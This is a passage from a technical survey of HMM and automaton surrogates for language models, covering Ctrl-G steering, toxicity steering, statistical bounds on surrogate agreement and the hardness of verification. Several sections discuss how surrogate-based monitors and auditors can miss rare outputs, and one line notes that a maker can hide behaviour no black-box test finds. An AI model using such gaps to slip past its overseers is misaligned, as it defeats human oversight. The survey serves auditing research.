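with both averages taken over texts x sampled from the language model. The HMM's parameters appear only in the second average, so maximising that average is the same as minimising the divergence.

Zhang and colleagues distilled a version of GPT-2 large that they had first tuned on short sentences describing everyday scenes. They trained an HMM with 4,096 states for 40 rounds, each on 200,000 new 32-token texts sampled from the model, or eight million in all. Sampling tends to take longer than training. For a similar HMM, *TRACE Back from the Future* reports 18 hours to sample ten million texts and two hours to train, on one graphics processor. Unlike building a Markov model from a network's activations, this procedure needs only black-box access, though some providers limit how much text a user may generate.

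Fitting can fail even when the HMM is large enough to do better. Liu and colleagues trained HMMs with between 128 and 1,250 states on Wikipedia text and found that, from a random starting point, adding states soon stopped helping. Their remedy, latent variable distillation, borrows the hidden states from another network. At each position in the training texts, they fed the remaining tokens to BERT, a network that turns text into vectors, and grouped similar vectors into h clusters. The cluster number became the hidden state. With every state filled in, the best parameters follow directly from counting. This maximises a lower bound on the real objective, because the probability of a text together with one sequence of states can't exceed its probability summed over all sequences:

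log p(x) ≥ log p(x, z)

Liu and colleagues then used the result as the starting point for ordinary training. HMMs fitted this way kept improving as they grew. GeLaTo uses the same technique. A poor match to the language model may therefore reflect poor training as well as the limits of the model family, and a proof about those limits shows only how close the match could be at best.

### Steering a language model with an HMM

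Ctrl-G is the successor to GeLaTo. To meet a logical constraint α, the ideal method would sample each token from the language model's own distribution conditional on α being met by the end of the text. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to the ordinary next-token probability times the probability that the text will go on to satisfy α. The language model supplies the first factor. Nobody can compute the second exactly for a language model, so Ctrl-G substitutes the HMM's value:

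p(x_t | x_{<t}, α) ∝ p_LM(x_t | x_{<t}) × p_HMM(α | x_{<t}, x_t)

The user writes the constraint as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads tokens from left to right and changes state according to fixed rules. An automaton with three states can check that the phrase "gets cold" appears. It starts in the first state, moves to the second when it reads "gets", and moves to the third if "cold" comes next. It then stays in the third state, and it accepts any text that ends there. Standard algorithms combine automata to express "and", "or" and "not".

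Ctrl-G then works backward from the end of the text. Let B_t(i, s) be the probability that the automaton will finish in an accepting state, given that after t tokens the HMM is in state i and the automaton is in state s. At the last position, B_n(i, s) is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Before that,

B_t(i, s) = Σ_j p(j | i) × Σ_x p(x | j) × B_{t+1}(j, δ(s, x))

where δ(s, x) is the automaton's state after it reads token x. The formula averages over every next hidden state and every next token, using values already computed for the following position. The program fills in this table once, before generation begins. At each step it then needs only the current probabilities of the hidden states, which the forward algorithm provides, and a weighted average of the entries in B.

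Sampling a text takes time O(nmh²), where n is the text's length, m is the number of edges in the automaton, and h is the number of hidden states. The "gets cold" automaton has six edges, so with 32 tokens and 32,768 hidden states, sampling takes roughly 200 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. Doubling the number of hidden states quadruples the work. The automaton can also make sampling too slow, because combining several conditions with "and" can multiply their numbers of states.

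### Why satisfying every constraint does not require fidelity

In the CommonGen benchmark, each sentence must include three to five given words, such as "car", "snow" and "drive", in any of their forms. Ctrl-G met this constraint in 100% of cases. Two competing methods that steer GPT-2 without an HMM met it in 47.0% and 98.8% of cases.

A perfect score here is not evidence that the HMM resembles the language model. Suppose the language model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third would make the constraint impossible to meet. A good HMM might estimate the chance of meeting the constraint as 0.01 after the first token, 0.10 after the second and 0 after the third. Multiplying these by the language model's probabilities and rescaling gives 17%, 83% and 0%. A bad HMM that estimates 0.05 after each of the first two tokens and 0 after the third gives 67%,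 33% and 0%. The two HMMs give quite different probabilities for the first two tokens, but both rule out the third.

The zero comes from the automaton. If no continuation leads to an accepting state, every term in the backward sum is zero, whatever the HMM's parameters are. An untrained HMM with random positive parameters would give the same guarantee, as long as some text satisfies the constraint.

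*Adaptable Logical Control* also compares Ctrl-G with guidance, a tool that only removes tokens that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Ctrl-G becomes the same kind of method if every nonzero HMM probability is replaced by 1. When asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", both tools satisfied the constraint, but guidance produced a garbled fragment with the phrase stuck on the end, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

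The HMM's fidelity to the language model affects the quality of the text. Zhang and colleagues saved copies of their HMM during training and steered GPT-2 with each one. As the HMM's fit to GPT-2 improved, so did the BLEU score of the generated text, which measures overlap with human-written sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. On the CommonGen test set, GeLaTo scored 29.0 with a 4,096-state HMM and Ctrl-G scored 31.5 with a 32,768-state HMM. Both satisfied the constraints 100% of the time.

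A test in which Ctrl-G had to fill a gap in the middle of a story provides better evidence. The language model was given only the text before the gap, so the HMM had to steer it toward something that would fit the text after the gap. When there were no other constraints, human raters gave Ctrl-G's insertions an average quality of 3.77 out of 5, against 2.68 for a version of the same language model trained specifically to fill gaps. To help this much, the HMM must have captured some information about how stories continue.

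Even so, text quality is an indirect measure of fidelity. In the story test, each system generated 128 candidates and kept the one with the highest probability under its language model, which would hide some of the HMM's mistakes. The steering rule also uses only ratios. If the HMM underestimated the chance of success by a factor of 100 after every token, rescaling would remove the error. But an HMM estimate of how often the language model will produce a dangerous phrase would still be off by a factor of 100.

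### The capacity of the hidden state

Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, prove the general form of the limit on an HMM's memory, which is ten bits for 1,024 states. Let I(past; future) be the mutual information between the two parts of a text, which is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. Then

I(past; future) ≤ H(z_t) ≤ log₂ h

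where H(z_t) is the entropy of the hidden state. The proof is short. The past affects the future only through the state, so it can't reveal more about the future than it reveals about the state. It can't reveal more about the state than the state's entropy, and a variable with h possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ h bits.

With 32,768 states, the limit is 15 bits. Identifying one token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes 15.6 bits if all tokens are equally likely, so even this large HMM could not reliably store an arbitrary token and repeat it later. Ordinary text is more predictable, and much of the information needed to predict the next few words may fit into 15 bits. But the limit becomes a problem when a text depends on unpredictable details, such as a password or an account number mentioned earlier.

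Doubling the number of hidden states, h, in an HMM adds one bit of memory but makes the transition table four times as large. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tried Monarch matrices, a compressed format in which the table grows with h^1.5 instead of h². With equal compute, the larger compressed HMMs were not significantly better than smaller ordinary ones.

### Mixed outputs and fixed routing

An HMM also has trouble with confident predictions. Its next-token distribution is a weighted average of h fixed distributions, one for each state:

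p(x_t | past) = Σ_i p(z_t = i | past) × p(x_t | i)

An HMM's next-token probabilities are a weighted average of its states' probabilities, so it can give a token more than 50% only if some state does so by itself. Each state can do this for only one token. An HMM with 4,096 states can therefore give more than 50% to at most 4,096 different tokens, about 8% of GPT-2's vocabulary. Even with 32,768 states, at least 17,489 tokens can never get more than 50% in any context. Training will tend to assign states to common tokens, so the ones left out will mostly be rare. A language model, by contrast, can give a probability near 1 to the second half of an unusual name once it has produced the first half.

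In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They built a "Logit-HMM", which passes the logarithms of the state probabilities through a linear layer and then a softmax. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use softmax to turn scores into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so it can produce very confident predictions from few numbers. On a small set of newspaper text, the Logit-HMM did about as well as a two-layer transformer. On a larger set of Wikipedia text, it still easily beat the ordinary HMM but did worse than the transformer. The opposite change, giving a transformer averaged outputs, made the transformer worse.

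Those models had between 8 and 128 states, so the averaging probably hurt them much more than it would hurt an HMM with 32,768 states. With the repair, the prediction passes through a softmax and is no longer a weighted sum over states, so the backward recurrence that made the HMM useful no longer applies.

Zhao and colleagues' other concern is how circuits combine information from different parts of a text. In most large circuits, a fixed tree that the designer chooses before training determines which groups of tokens the product nodes may join. An HMM's tree splits off one token at a time from the left. A transformer can instead connect different positions for each input. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any circuit with a fixed tree, the variables can be divided into two groups between which the circuit can represent interactions about as rich as a transformer's, but the division has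 to match the tree.

They demonstrated this with artificial sequences in which tokens copied either a neighbour or a distant token. They trained circuits with two layouts, one suited to each kind of copying, and measured average negative log-likelihood per token, where lower is better:

| Data | Circuit laid out for neighbours | Circuit laid out for distant copies | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
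| Neighbouring copies | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant copies | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

The circuit nearly matches the transformer with the right layout, but with the wrong one it gives the correct token about 1/23 as much probability on average. The evidence that fixed layouts do badly is weaker for real language, even though real language mixes local and distant dependencies. When Zhao and colleagues forced transformers to use fixed connections, the loss on newspaper text rose only from 3.818 to 3.827 or 3.871, depending on the layout.

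A circuit can combine several layouts under one sum node and still give exact marginals. On artificial data with both kinds of copying, combining layouts reduced the loss to 5.431, from 6.219 for the best single layout. On newspaper text, the loss was 6.527 in both cases. Zhao and colleagues prove that some functions have compact circuits only if the layout can vary, but nobody yet knows how to train such circuits well on real text.

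### How large the gap is

Yidou-Weng and colleagues compared the predictions of a plain HMM, distilled from GPT-2 large, for the prefixes "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". A reader would expect "season" or "game" to be much more likely after the first, but the HMM gave almost identical predictions for both.

Their remedy is a hybrid called LTLA, for "Learning to Look Ahead". It keeps the HMM for computing over future text but lets the language model summarise the past:

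q(future | past) = Σ_i q_enc(z_t = i | past) × q(future | z_t = i)

In the default version, q_enc is a single trained layer that converts GPT-2's internal vector for the text so far into probabilities for the hidden states. The second factor is still an HMM, so the backward recurrence works as before and Ctrl-G can reuse its table. With the coach prefix, the hybrid did shift toward "season" and "game". The 15-bit limit still applies at each position, but the hybrid can pass on a new selection of bits each time because the language model processes the whole text at every step. The hybrid requires white-box access because q_enc takes GPT-2's internal vectors as input.

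The hybrid's perplexity on GPT-2's own continuations was about 10–15% lower than the plain HMM's across the sizes tested, and 60% lower for the very next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means a better match. A 60% reduction in perplexity is a reduction of 0.92 in KL divergence (in natural logarithms). Because the hybrid's own divergence can't be negative, the plain HMM's next-token divergence from GPT-2 must be at least 0.92. On average, the plain HMM gives the token that GPT-2 produces less than 40% of the probability that GPT-2 does. By the same reasoning, its error over longer continuations is at least 0.11 to 0.16 per token. The true gaps exceed these minimums by the hybrid's own divergence from GPT-2.

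The largest of these errors don't show up in steering, because the language model itself supplies the next-token probabilities and the HMM only predicts what comes later. They would affect a monitor that used the HMM in place of the language model.

The hybrid's benefits are less clear in the steered text. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report a CommonGen BLEU score of 32.1 for the hybrid and 29.0 for a standard HMM. But 29.0 is GeLaTo's score from 2023, and Ctrl-G had already reached 31.5 with a larger plain HMM. The differences were smaller when Yidou-Weng and colleagues ran the models side by side. With texts of up to 32 tokens, the plain HMM scored 30.3, the default hybrid 31.1, and a hybrid with additional transformer layers 32.0. With texts of up to 20 tokens, the scores were 30.1, 30.3 and 29.7, respectively.

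Toxicity gives a similar picture. TRACE steers a language model away from toxic text by computing the expected non-toxicity of everything the HMM might emit next. To keep this exact, it scores a text by multiplying together one weight per token, each between 0 and 1. The weights then slot into the backward recurrence, where the sum over tokens becomes Σ_x p(x | j) w(x). Its evaluation used 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each, scored by an automatic toxicity classifier:

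| Model | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.254 | 0.385 | 25.57 |
| With a plain HMM (TRACE) | 0.016 | 0.163 | 29.83 |
| With the hybrid (LTLA) | 0.015 | 0.152 | 29.81 |

(Yidou-Weng and colleagues call the figures in the first column "average toxicity", but TRACE defines them as the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity here comes from a larger GPT-2 model and serves as a rough measure of fluency.)

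Steering with an HMM clearly works, but improving the HMM hardly matters. The values 0.016 and 0.015 correspond to about 160 and 150 prompts out of 10,000, a difference that could easily be chance. *TRACE Back from the Future* also compares HMMs trained on one million and ten million samples, using Google's Gemma-2B. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation was 0.03 with the one-million-sample HMM and 0.02 with the ten-million-sample HMM, against 0.23 without steering. That test used only 1,000 prompts, so the two HMMs differ by about ten prompts.

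The toxicity score is also a rough surrogate. It gives each token a single weight, so it can't account for a harmless word becoming an insult in context. Its cross-entropy loss against the automatic classifier was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural network. TRACE's calculation is exact for the HMM and the token weights, but both are approximations. TRACE's success suggests that avoiding toxic text mostly requires avoiding certain words, for which a crude model of future text is enough.

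### Rare constraints and a changing target

CommonGen is also an easy test because the HMM's training texts were full of the kinds of words that the constraints later required. Zhang and colleagues had tuned GPT-2 on CommonGen sentences before sampling those texts from it. Someone worried about safety is more likely to ask about a phrase that the language model almost never produces. If the phrase appears in one text out of 100 million, ten million samples will probably not include it. The HMM still assigns it a probability, using states learned from more common text, but that probability has not been checked against any sample containing the phrase.

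A good overall fit gives little protection. If P is the language model's distribution and Q is the HMM's, then for any constraint α

KL(P given α ‖ Q given α) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) / P(α)

This follows from splitting the total divergence into the part from texts that satisfy α and the part from all other texts. If the total divergence were only 0.001, far lower than that of any HMM described above, and α had a probability of one in a million, the bound would still allow a divergence of 1,000 among the texts that satisfy α, which is too loose to give any assurance.

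*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* describes Ctrl-R, a method that uses an HMM while training a language model on mathematics problems. The HMM steers some of the model's answers to include phrases such as "thinking in reverse" or "look for a pattern", so that the model tries kinds of reasoning it would seldom try unaided. The researchers fitted the HMM to about two million samples, 1,000 for each of 2,000 problems. Each sample was 500 tokens long, but answers during training could run to 10,240 tokens for the smaller language model and 20,480 for the larger one.

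For each steered answer, Ctrl-R computes a weight w, the answer's probability under the unsteered model divided by its probability under steering. With a perfect HMM, steering would sample from the model's own distribution restricted to answers that contain the phrase. Every answer to a given problem under a given constraint would then have the same weight, equal to the model's probability of using the phrase without steering. Any spread in the weights would therefore be a useful measure of the HMM's error that requires no extra computation.

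A large share of the weights were below 10⁻⁷. The published figures pool different problems and phrases, so they can't be used to separate the effect of the phrases' rarity from that of the HMM. But the HMM seems to have been at least partly responsible, because answers with weights below 10⁻⁶ were often nonsense. In one, the model solved a triangle problem, gave its final answer, and then wrote "casino hotel school breakfast" and a lot of other gibberish before satisfying the constraint with the required phrase, "Going back". This would be expected if the HMM had overestimated the chance that the phrase would appear later on its own.

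Ctrl-R reduces the bad answers' influence on training by weighting each steered answer in proportion to w raised to a power. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a power of 0.2 gave an average score of 33.85% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 32.58% without steering. Weighting all steered answers equally reduced the score to 31.79%. Using w itself, which fully corrects for the steering, gave 32.46%, probably because the steered answers then had almost no influence.

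The HMM also becomes outdated as the language model trains, because Ctrl-R distils it once, from the initial model, and reuses it throughout. Training made the model use several of the target kinds of reasoning more often, so the HMM was outdated on the behaviour that the training was meant to encourage. Ctrl-R can tolerate this because it computes the probability of each sampled answer under both the current model and the steered one, and can reweight the answer accordingly. An auditor who used the same HMM to estimate the chance of an output that nobody had yet sampled would have no such weight to correct the estimate.

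## What can be proved about checking agreement

Most evidence about a surrogate comes from a finite number of tests. Suppose someone draws n inputs at random, runs the target and the surrogate on each, and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

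Even if the models agree on all 10,000 test inputs, they may still disagree on 3 in every 10,000 inputs. In a system that handles a million inputs a day, that would be 300 disagreements a day. A trigger that occurs in one input per million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in the 10,000 tests. The tester needs about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

The rule holds for models of any size, and it requires only black-box access. But each test must be an independent draw from the distribution that the claim is about, and the developer must fix the surrogate before testing starts. If the developer finds a disagreement, refits the surrogate and runs the same inputs again, a clean result no longer supports the 3/n bound. (One disagreement in n fresh tests gives a bound of about 4.7/n.)

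For numerical outputs, the tester has to pick a tolerance t and count any larger difference as a disagreement. If both models output probabilities, no difference can exceed 1, so n tests without a disagreement give a mean squared disagreement D of at most t² + 3/n. With a tolerance of 0.05 and 10,000 tests, this bound is 0.0028. If the outputs have no limit, a single rare input could make D arbitrarily large, so tests without a disagreement don't bound it.

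### Carrying a test result over to other inputs

Let P be the distribution of the test inputs and Q the distribution of the inputs that the system later receives. Let e(x) be 1 if the models disagree at x and 0 if they agree. Then the disagreement rate under Q is

Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ (Q(x)/P(x)) × P(x) e(x) ≤ W × Σ P(x) e(x)

where W is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x). (For continuous inputs, the same argument works with densities and integrals.) The new disagreement rate is at most W times the old one. If no input is more than 50 times as common in use as it was in testing, 10,000 clean tests bound the disagreement rate in use at 50 × 0.0003, or 1.5%.

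The bound can be exact. In the earlier ReLU example, one input in a thousand was negative, and the straight-line surrogate was wrong on every negative input. If every input in use is negative, W is 1,000 and the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is the true disagreement rate.

If P gives no probability to some inputs that Q includes, no finite W exists. The tests then provide no information about those inputs, and the surrogate could be wrong on all of them. A tester may still be able to apply the bound to the rest. If 2% of the inputs in use are of a kind the tests never included, the tester can apply the bound to the other 98% and add 0.02 for the untested 2%.

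W also grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose an input has 100 independent features, and no value of any feature is more than 10% more common in use than in testing. W can be as large as 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and 10,000 clean tests then guarantee nothing about agreement in use. People seldom know Q before they deploy a system, so guarantees for shifted inputs usually assume a limit on W or a similar measure.

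### Why local explanations are hard to audit

A local surrogate covers a neighbourhood containing a share λ of all inputs. Restricting P to that neighbourhood multiplies the probability of every input in it by 1/λ, so W = 1/λ. For a neighbourhood containing one input in 10,000, the bound after 10,000 clean tests is 3, which is useless because the rate can't exceed 1.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that no strategy lets auditors with limited access avoid this. Their auditor might be a group of job applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they received from a company. Each explanation consists of a region around one applicant and a simple classifier that should match the company's model there. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations whose classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen fraction of its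 region.

If λ is the probability of the smallest region, the auditor needs roughly 1/λ applicants, apart from factors that depend on the required precision. With many fewer, the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing method that needs data in proportion to 1/λ, so the dependence on λ is close to the best possible. The lower bound covers yes-or-no decisions and almost any distribution of applicants. It is a worst-case result, meaning that for each auditor there is some model and set of explanations that the auditor will misjudge, so a particular company's explanations might be easier to check.

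The region where a linear explanation is accurate can be very small. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the target gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that covers a ball around the point either disagrees with the target on at least a sixth of the ball's data or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion. They expect explanations of photographs to be similarly narrow, but they do not measure this.

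The result no longer applies if the auditor can query the target at inputs they choose. If 300 queries inside a region turn up no disagreement, the auditor can bound the disagreement rate there at 1%, however small the region is. This takes only black-box access, which a company could grant without revealing its model. The auditor would still need to draw realistic inputs from the region, and LIME's own sampler is not good at that.

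### Certifying agreement on every input

All of these bounds tolerate some disagreement. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, state that a sound black-box verifier may need about as many queries as there are possible inputs. They give no proof, but the argument is short. Suppose a verifier certifies that a surrogate g equals the target f without having queried some input x. Another target that differs from f only at x would have returned the same answers to every query, so the verifier would have wrongly certified that target too. Choosing queries at random barely helps. If the only disagreement is equally likely to be at any of N inputs, q different queries find it with probability q/N. For GPT-2 and texts of 32 tokens, N is about 10^150.

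This argument assumes that the target could be any function. A verifier who knows that the target is linear in d features can determine it with d + 1 well-chosen queries. Knowing a limit on how fast the outputs can change also helps, because each query then limits what the outputs can be at nearby inputs. But testing every combination of ten features between 0 and 1, at intervals of 0.1, takes more than ten billion queries. Agarwal and colleagues add that training a transformer to respect such a limit everywhere tends to reduce its accuracy, and that the resulting guarantees cover only very small changes to the input.

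A model's maker can also create worst cases deliberately. Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the maker can hide behaviour that no efficient black-box test will find.

A verifier with white-box access can reason about the target's structure instead of querying every input. The obstacle is then the amount of computation.

### Comparing a tree with an ensemble of trees

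An ensemble is a group of decision trees that vote on each prediction. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest single tree that matches a given ensemble on every possible input. They prove that finding this tree is NP-hard, and so is even checking whether a proposed tree matches the ensemble.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a hard problem that asks whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies k conditions, each similar to "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Vidal and colleagues turn each condition into a small tree that predicts TRUE when the condition holds, then add k − 1 trees that always predict FALSE. A majority of the 2k − 1 votes is k, so the ensemble predicts TRUE only when all k conditions hold. The simplest possible surrogate, a tree with one leaf that always predicts FALSE, matches the ensemble everywhere if and only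 if no assignment satisfies all the conditions. A method that could always check this surrogate quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The construction also produces very rare disagreements. With 30 variables and exactly one assignment that satisfies the conditions, the surrogate is wrong on one input in about a billion. The result also holds for neural networks with yes-or-no inputs, because a small ReLU network can encode the same conditions, with one unit for each condition and one more to check that they all hold.

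Vidal and Ferry point out that a program can compare two single trees in polynomial time. It takes each pair of leaves, one from each tree, and checks whether their regions overlap and their predictions differ. Trees with 100 and 1,000 leaves have 100,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

NP-hardness also doesn't mean that moderate-sized problems are impractical to solve. The thresholds in an ensemble's trees divide the input space into finitely many boxes, and the ensemble's prediction is constant inside each box. Vidal and colleagues used this to compute exact trees for forests of ten trees, each of depth at most three, trained on six datasets with 7 to 17 features. Finding the shallowest exact tree took 39 seconds on average for breast cancer data and under a second for each of the other datasets. The running time grows exponentially with the number of features, so they also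 tried a faster method whose tree is still exact but not necessarily the smallest. It samples 1,000 boxes in a region and, if the ensemble gives them all the same class, uses an optimisation solver either to prove that the whole region has that class or to find an exception. This method took less than a minute on a dataset with 50 features.

Exact agreement made the trees much larger. The forests had about 51 leaves in total, while the shallowest exact trees averaged 567. Vidal and colleagues then removed every split that had no training examples on one side, which left 33 leaves and changed the average accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.3%. Around 94% of the exact tree's leaves had therefore covered only combinations of features that never occurred in the training data. Some of those combinations are impossible, such as a pregnant man in a medical dataset, and need no explanation. Others may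 just be rare, and the pruned tree, though far easier to read, is no longer guaranteed to agree with the forest on them.

A compromise is to require exact agreement only on plausible inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe recent work that does this when shrinking ensembles, using a plausibility score set to include a chosen share of the data. The guarantee then depends on how well the score identifies plausible inputs, and it does not cover the implausible ones, where someone might be looking for strange behaviour.

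### Comparing an automaton with a recurrent language model

A weighted automaton resembles the automata that Ctrl-G uses for constraints, but every move between states has a weight, and several paths may fit the same text. It scores a text by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. An HMM is equivalent to a weighted automaton whose weights are probabilities. A recurrent network also reads one token at a time, but it updates a vector of numbers instead of moving between states.

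Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that it is undecidable whether a weighted automaton and a recurrent language model with ReLU units score every text identically, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU recurrent network can simulate any computer program. It compares a single-state automaton, which gives a text of n copies of the letter "a" a probability of 1/2^(n+1), with a network that simulates a program and gives the same probabilities for as long as the program keeps running. The two models are equivalent exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Nor can any algorithm compute a distance between two such models that is zero only when they are equal, because checking whether that distance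 is zero would decide equivalence.

These results require texts of unlimited length and arithmetic of unlimited precision. They also cover networks whose scores do not add up to 1. They do not apply directly to real language models, which have finite memory and a limited context.

With a maximum length m, the problem becomes decidable but is EXP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description. The proof again uses a one-letter alphabet, so there are only m + 1 texts to compare, and a computer could still try them all. The growth is exponential because m is written in binary, where a limit of a million takes only 20 digits.

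Marzouk and de la Higuera also consider networks known to define a proper probability distribution. They ask whether the network and the automaton differ by more than c in the probability they give to any single text. An algorithm can always answer this. It lists texts one by one until those listed have a total probability of at least 1 − c under both models. The remaining texts then have a total probability of at most c under either model, so none of them can differ by more than c. Unfortunately, the largest difference can be small even when the models are very different. If two models each spread their probability evenly over a million texts, with no text in common, the largest difference for any one text would be one in a million.

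The question is NP-hard when restricted to texts up to a given length. The proof is another reduction from 3-SAT, and here the difficulty lies in the surrogate. The automaton encodes the conditions, while the network has just two hidden units and gives all texts of the same length the same probability. The question remains NP-hard even if the network's precision is limited, because the construction needs only two bits per number. Computing the probability of a text or of a constraint is easy with an HMM, but finding the text on which an HMM differs most from even a trivial model can be very hard.

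### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Comparing two weighted automata is much easier than comparing one with a language model, and classical algorithms can test whether they are equivalent. If researchers could convert a language model into an automaton, they could compare it exactly with an HMM. In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a method for a simplified transformer with one attention layer.

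The attention layer computes a key vector k and a value vector v for each token, and a query vector q for the latest token. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

h = Σ v_i exp(q·k_i) / Σ exp(q·k_i)

Both sums run over the tokens so far, so a recurrent network can store them and add to them as each token arrives. Agarwal and colleagues use this to replace the attention layer with a recurrent network.

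Their construction assumes one fixed query, but in the transformer the query changes with every new token, so totals computed with the old query are no longer correct. This gap looks repairable for their simplified model. The query there depends only on the last token, so the network could keep a separate pair of totals for each token in the vocabulary. The repair would fail with a second layer, because the query would then depend on the whole preceding text.

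The next step is to fit an automaton to the recurrent network. This starts with a table called a Hankel matrix, which has a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output on the beginning followed by the ending, so a row contains everything that a beginning implies about what may follow. If r is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give every row in the table, the table has rank r and an automaton with r states can reproduce the network exactly. In Marzouk and de la Higuera's one-letter example, each row is half the row before it, so the rank is 1 and one state is enough.

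For a real network the rank may be very large or infinite. Agarwal and colleagues limit beginnings and endings to θ tokens each and keep only the r strongest patterns in the table. If the limited table has rank r, they claim exact agreement on all texts of up to θ tokens. Otherwise, the error on each text is at most the size of the discarded part times a factor that depends on θ, r and the vocabulary size.

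The table would be far too large to build for a real language model. With GPT-2's vocabulary and θ = 2, it would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with θ, and they have not run the method on a real transformer. The method may be useful for small models with small vocabularies, where researchers could check the result by other means.

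### Testing closeness from samples

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a test that skips the conversion and needs only samples of the language model's text. It checks whether the model's distribution is within ε of a known automaton's, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all texts. The tester picks a length θ such that the automaton assigns longer texts a total probability below ε/3, and rejects the automaton if more than ε/3 of the model's samples are longer than θ. Otherwise, the tester applies an existing test for distributions over a finite set to the k possible texts of up to θ tokens.

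According to Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, the test accepts whenever the distance is below ε and rejects whenever it is above ε. This can't be right as written, because no finite number of samples can reliably distinguish a distance just below ε from one just above it. The finite test they rely on separates distances below ε/3 from distances above ε, so a correct theorem needs a gap in which either answer is allowed.

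Apart from constant factors, the number of samples required is

√k/ε² + (k/log k) × log(1/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong answer. This grows more slowly than k, so the tester does not have to see every possible text. But k itself is exponential in θ. For texts of up to two GPT-2 tokens, the second term is already more than 100 million, and for texts of 32 tokens the test is out of the question.

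Even a successful test would provide little evidence about rare behaviour. If the summed distance between two distributions is ε, the probability of any event can differ between them by up to ε/2. (Many researchers halve the sum and call the result total variation distance, in which case the limit is ε itself.) An event with probability below ε/2 under the language model can therefore have probability zero under the automaton. With ε = 0.01, the model could produce a dangerous instruction in one text out of 200 while the automaton never produced it, and the two would still count as close.

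To rule this out for events with a probability of one in a million, the tester would need an ε of about 0.000002. For two-token texts, the first term in the formula would then be about 10^16 samples. The number is this large mostly because the test covers every possible event at once. An auditor who can say in advance which event matters, and can recognise it in a text, doesn't need the automaton. Three million sampled texts without the event are enough to bound its probability at one in a million.

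## Experiments on inputs unlike those the surrogate was fitted to

The density-ratio bound gives no guarantee for kinds of input that were missing from the tests, but a surrogate may still match its target on them. Researchers can check this by fitting a surrogate to one kind of input and testing it on another.

### Simplified attention on bracket strings

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched, because the two must have the same type. It can do this by tracking nesting depth, the number of brackets open at each position. The trained models seemed to work roughly this way. The first layer computed the depth,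 and the second layer attended mostly to the latest unmatched bracket at the current depth.

The attention that an earlier token receives depends on how well its key vector matches the current query vector. Friedman and colleagues made surrogates by simplifying these vectors in the second layer and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For some surrogates, they used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, and kept only the first few. For others, they grouped similar vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They chose the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings.

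These surrogates have an advantage over a decision tree or an HMM because they keep most of the target network. Researchers who study networks' internals simplify in a similar way whenever they plot high-dimensional vectors in two or three dimensions.

Each test set contained 20,000 strings. Some had a familiar structure, meaning that the same sequence of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training with other bracket types. Others had a new structure, or nested up to 20 deep, whereas the training strings stopped at ten. The original models were almost perfect on familiar and new structures and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings. (Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners.)

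With four SVD directions, the surrogates agreed with the original models on nearly 100% of predictions for familiar structures. They agreed considerably less often on new structures, even though the original models still got almost everything right. The clustered surrogates showed the same drop in agreement. Anyone who studied only the surrogates would have concluded that the models generalise worse than they do.

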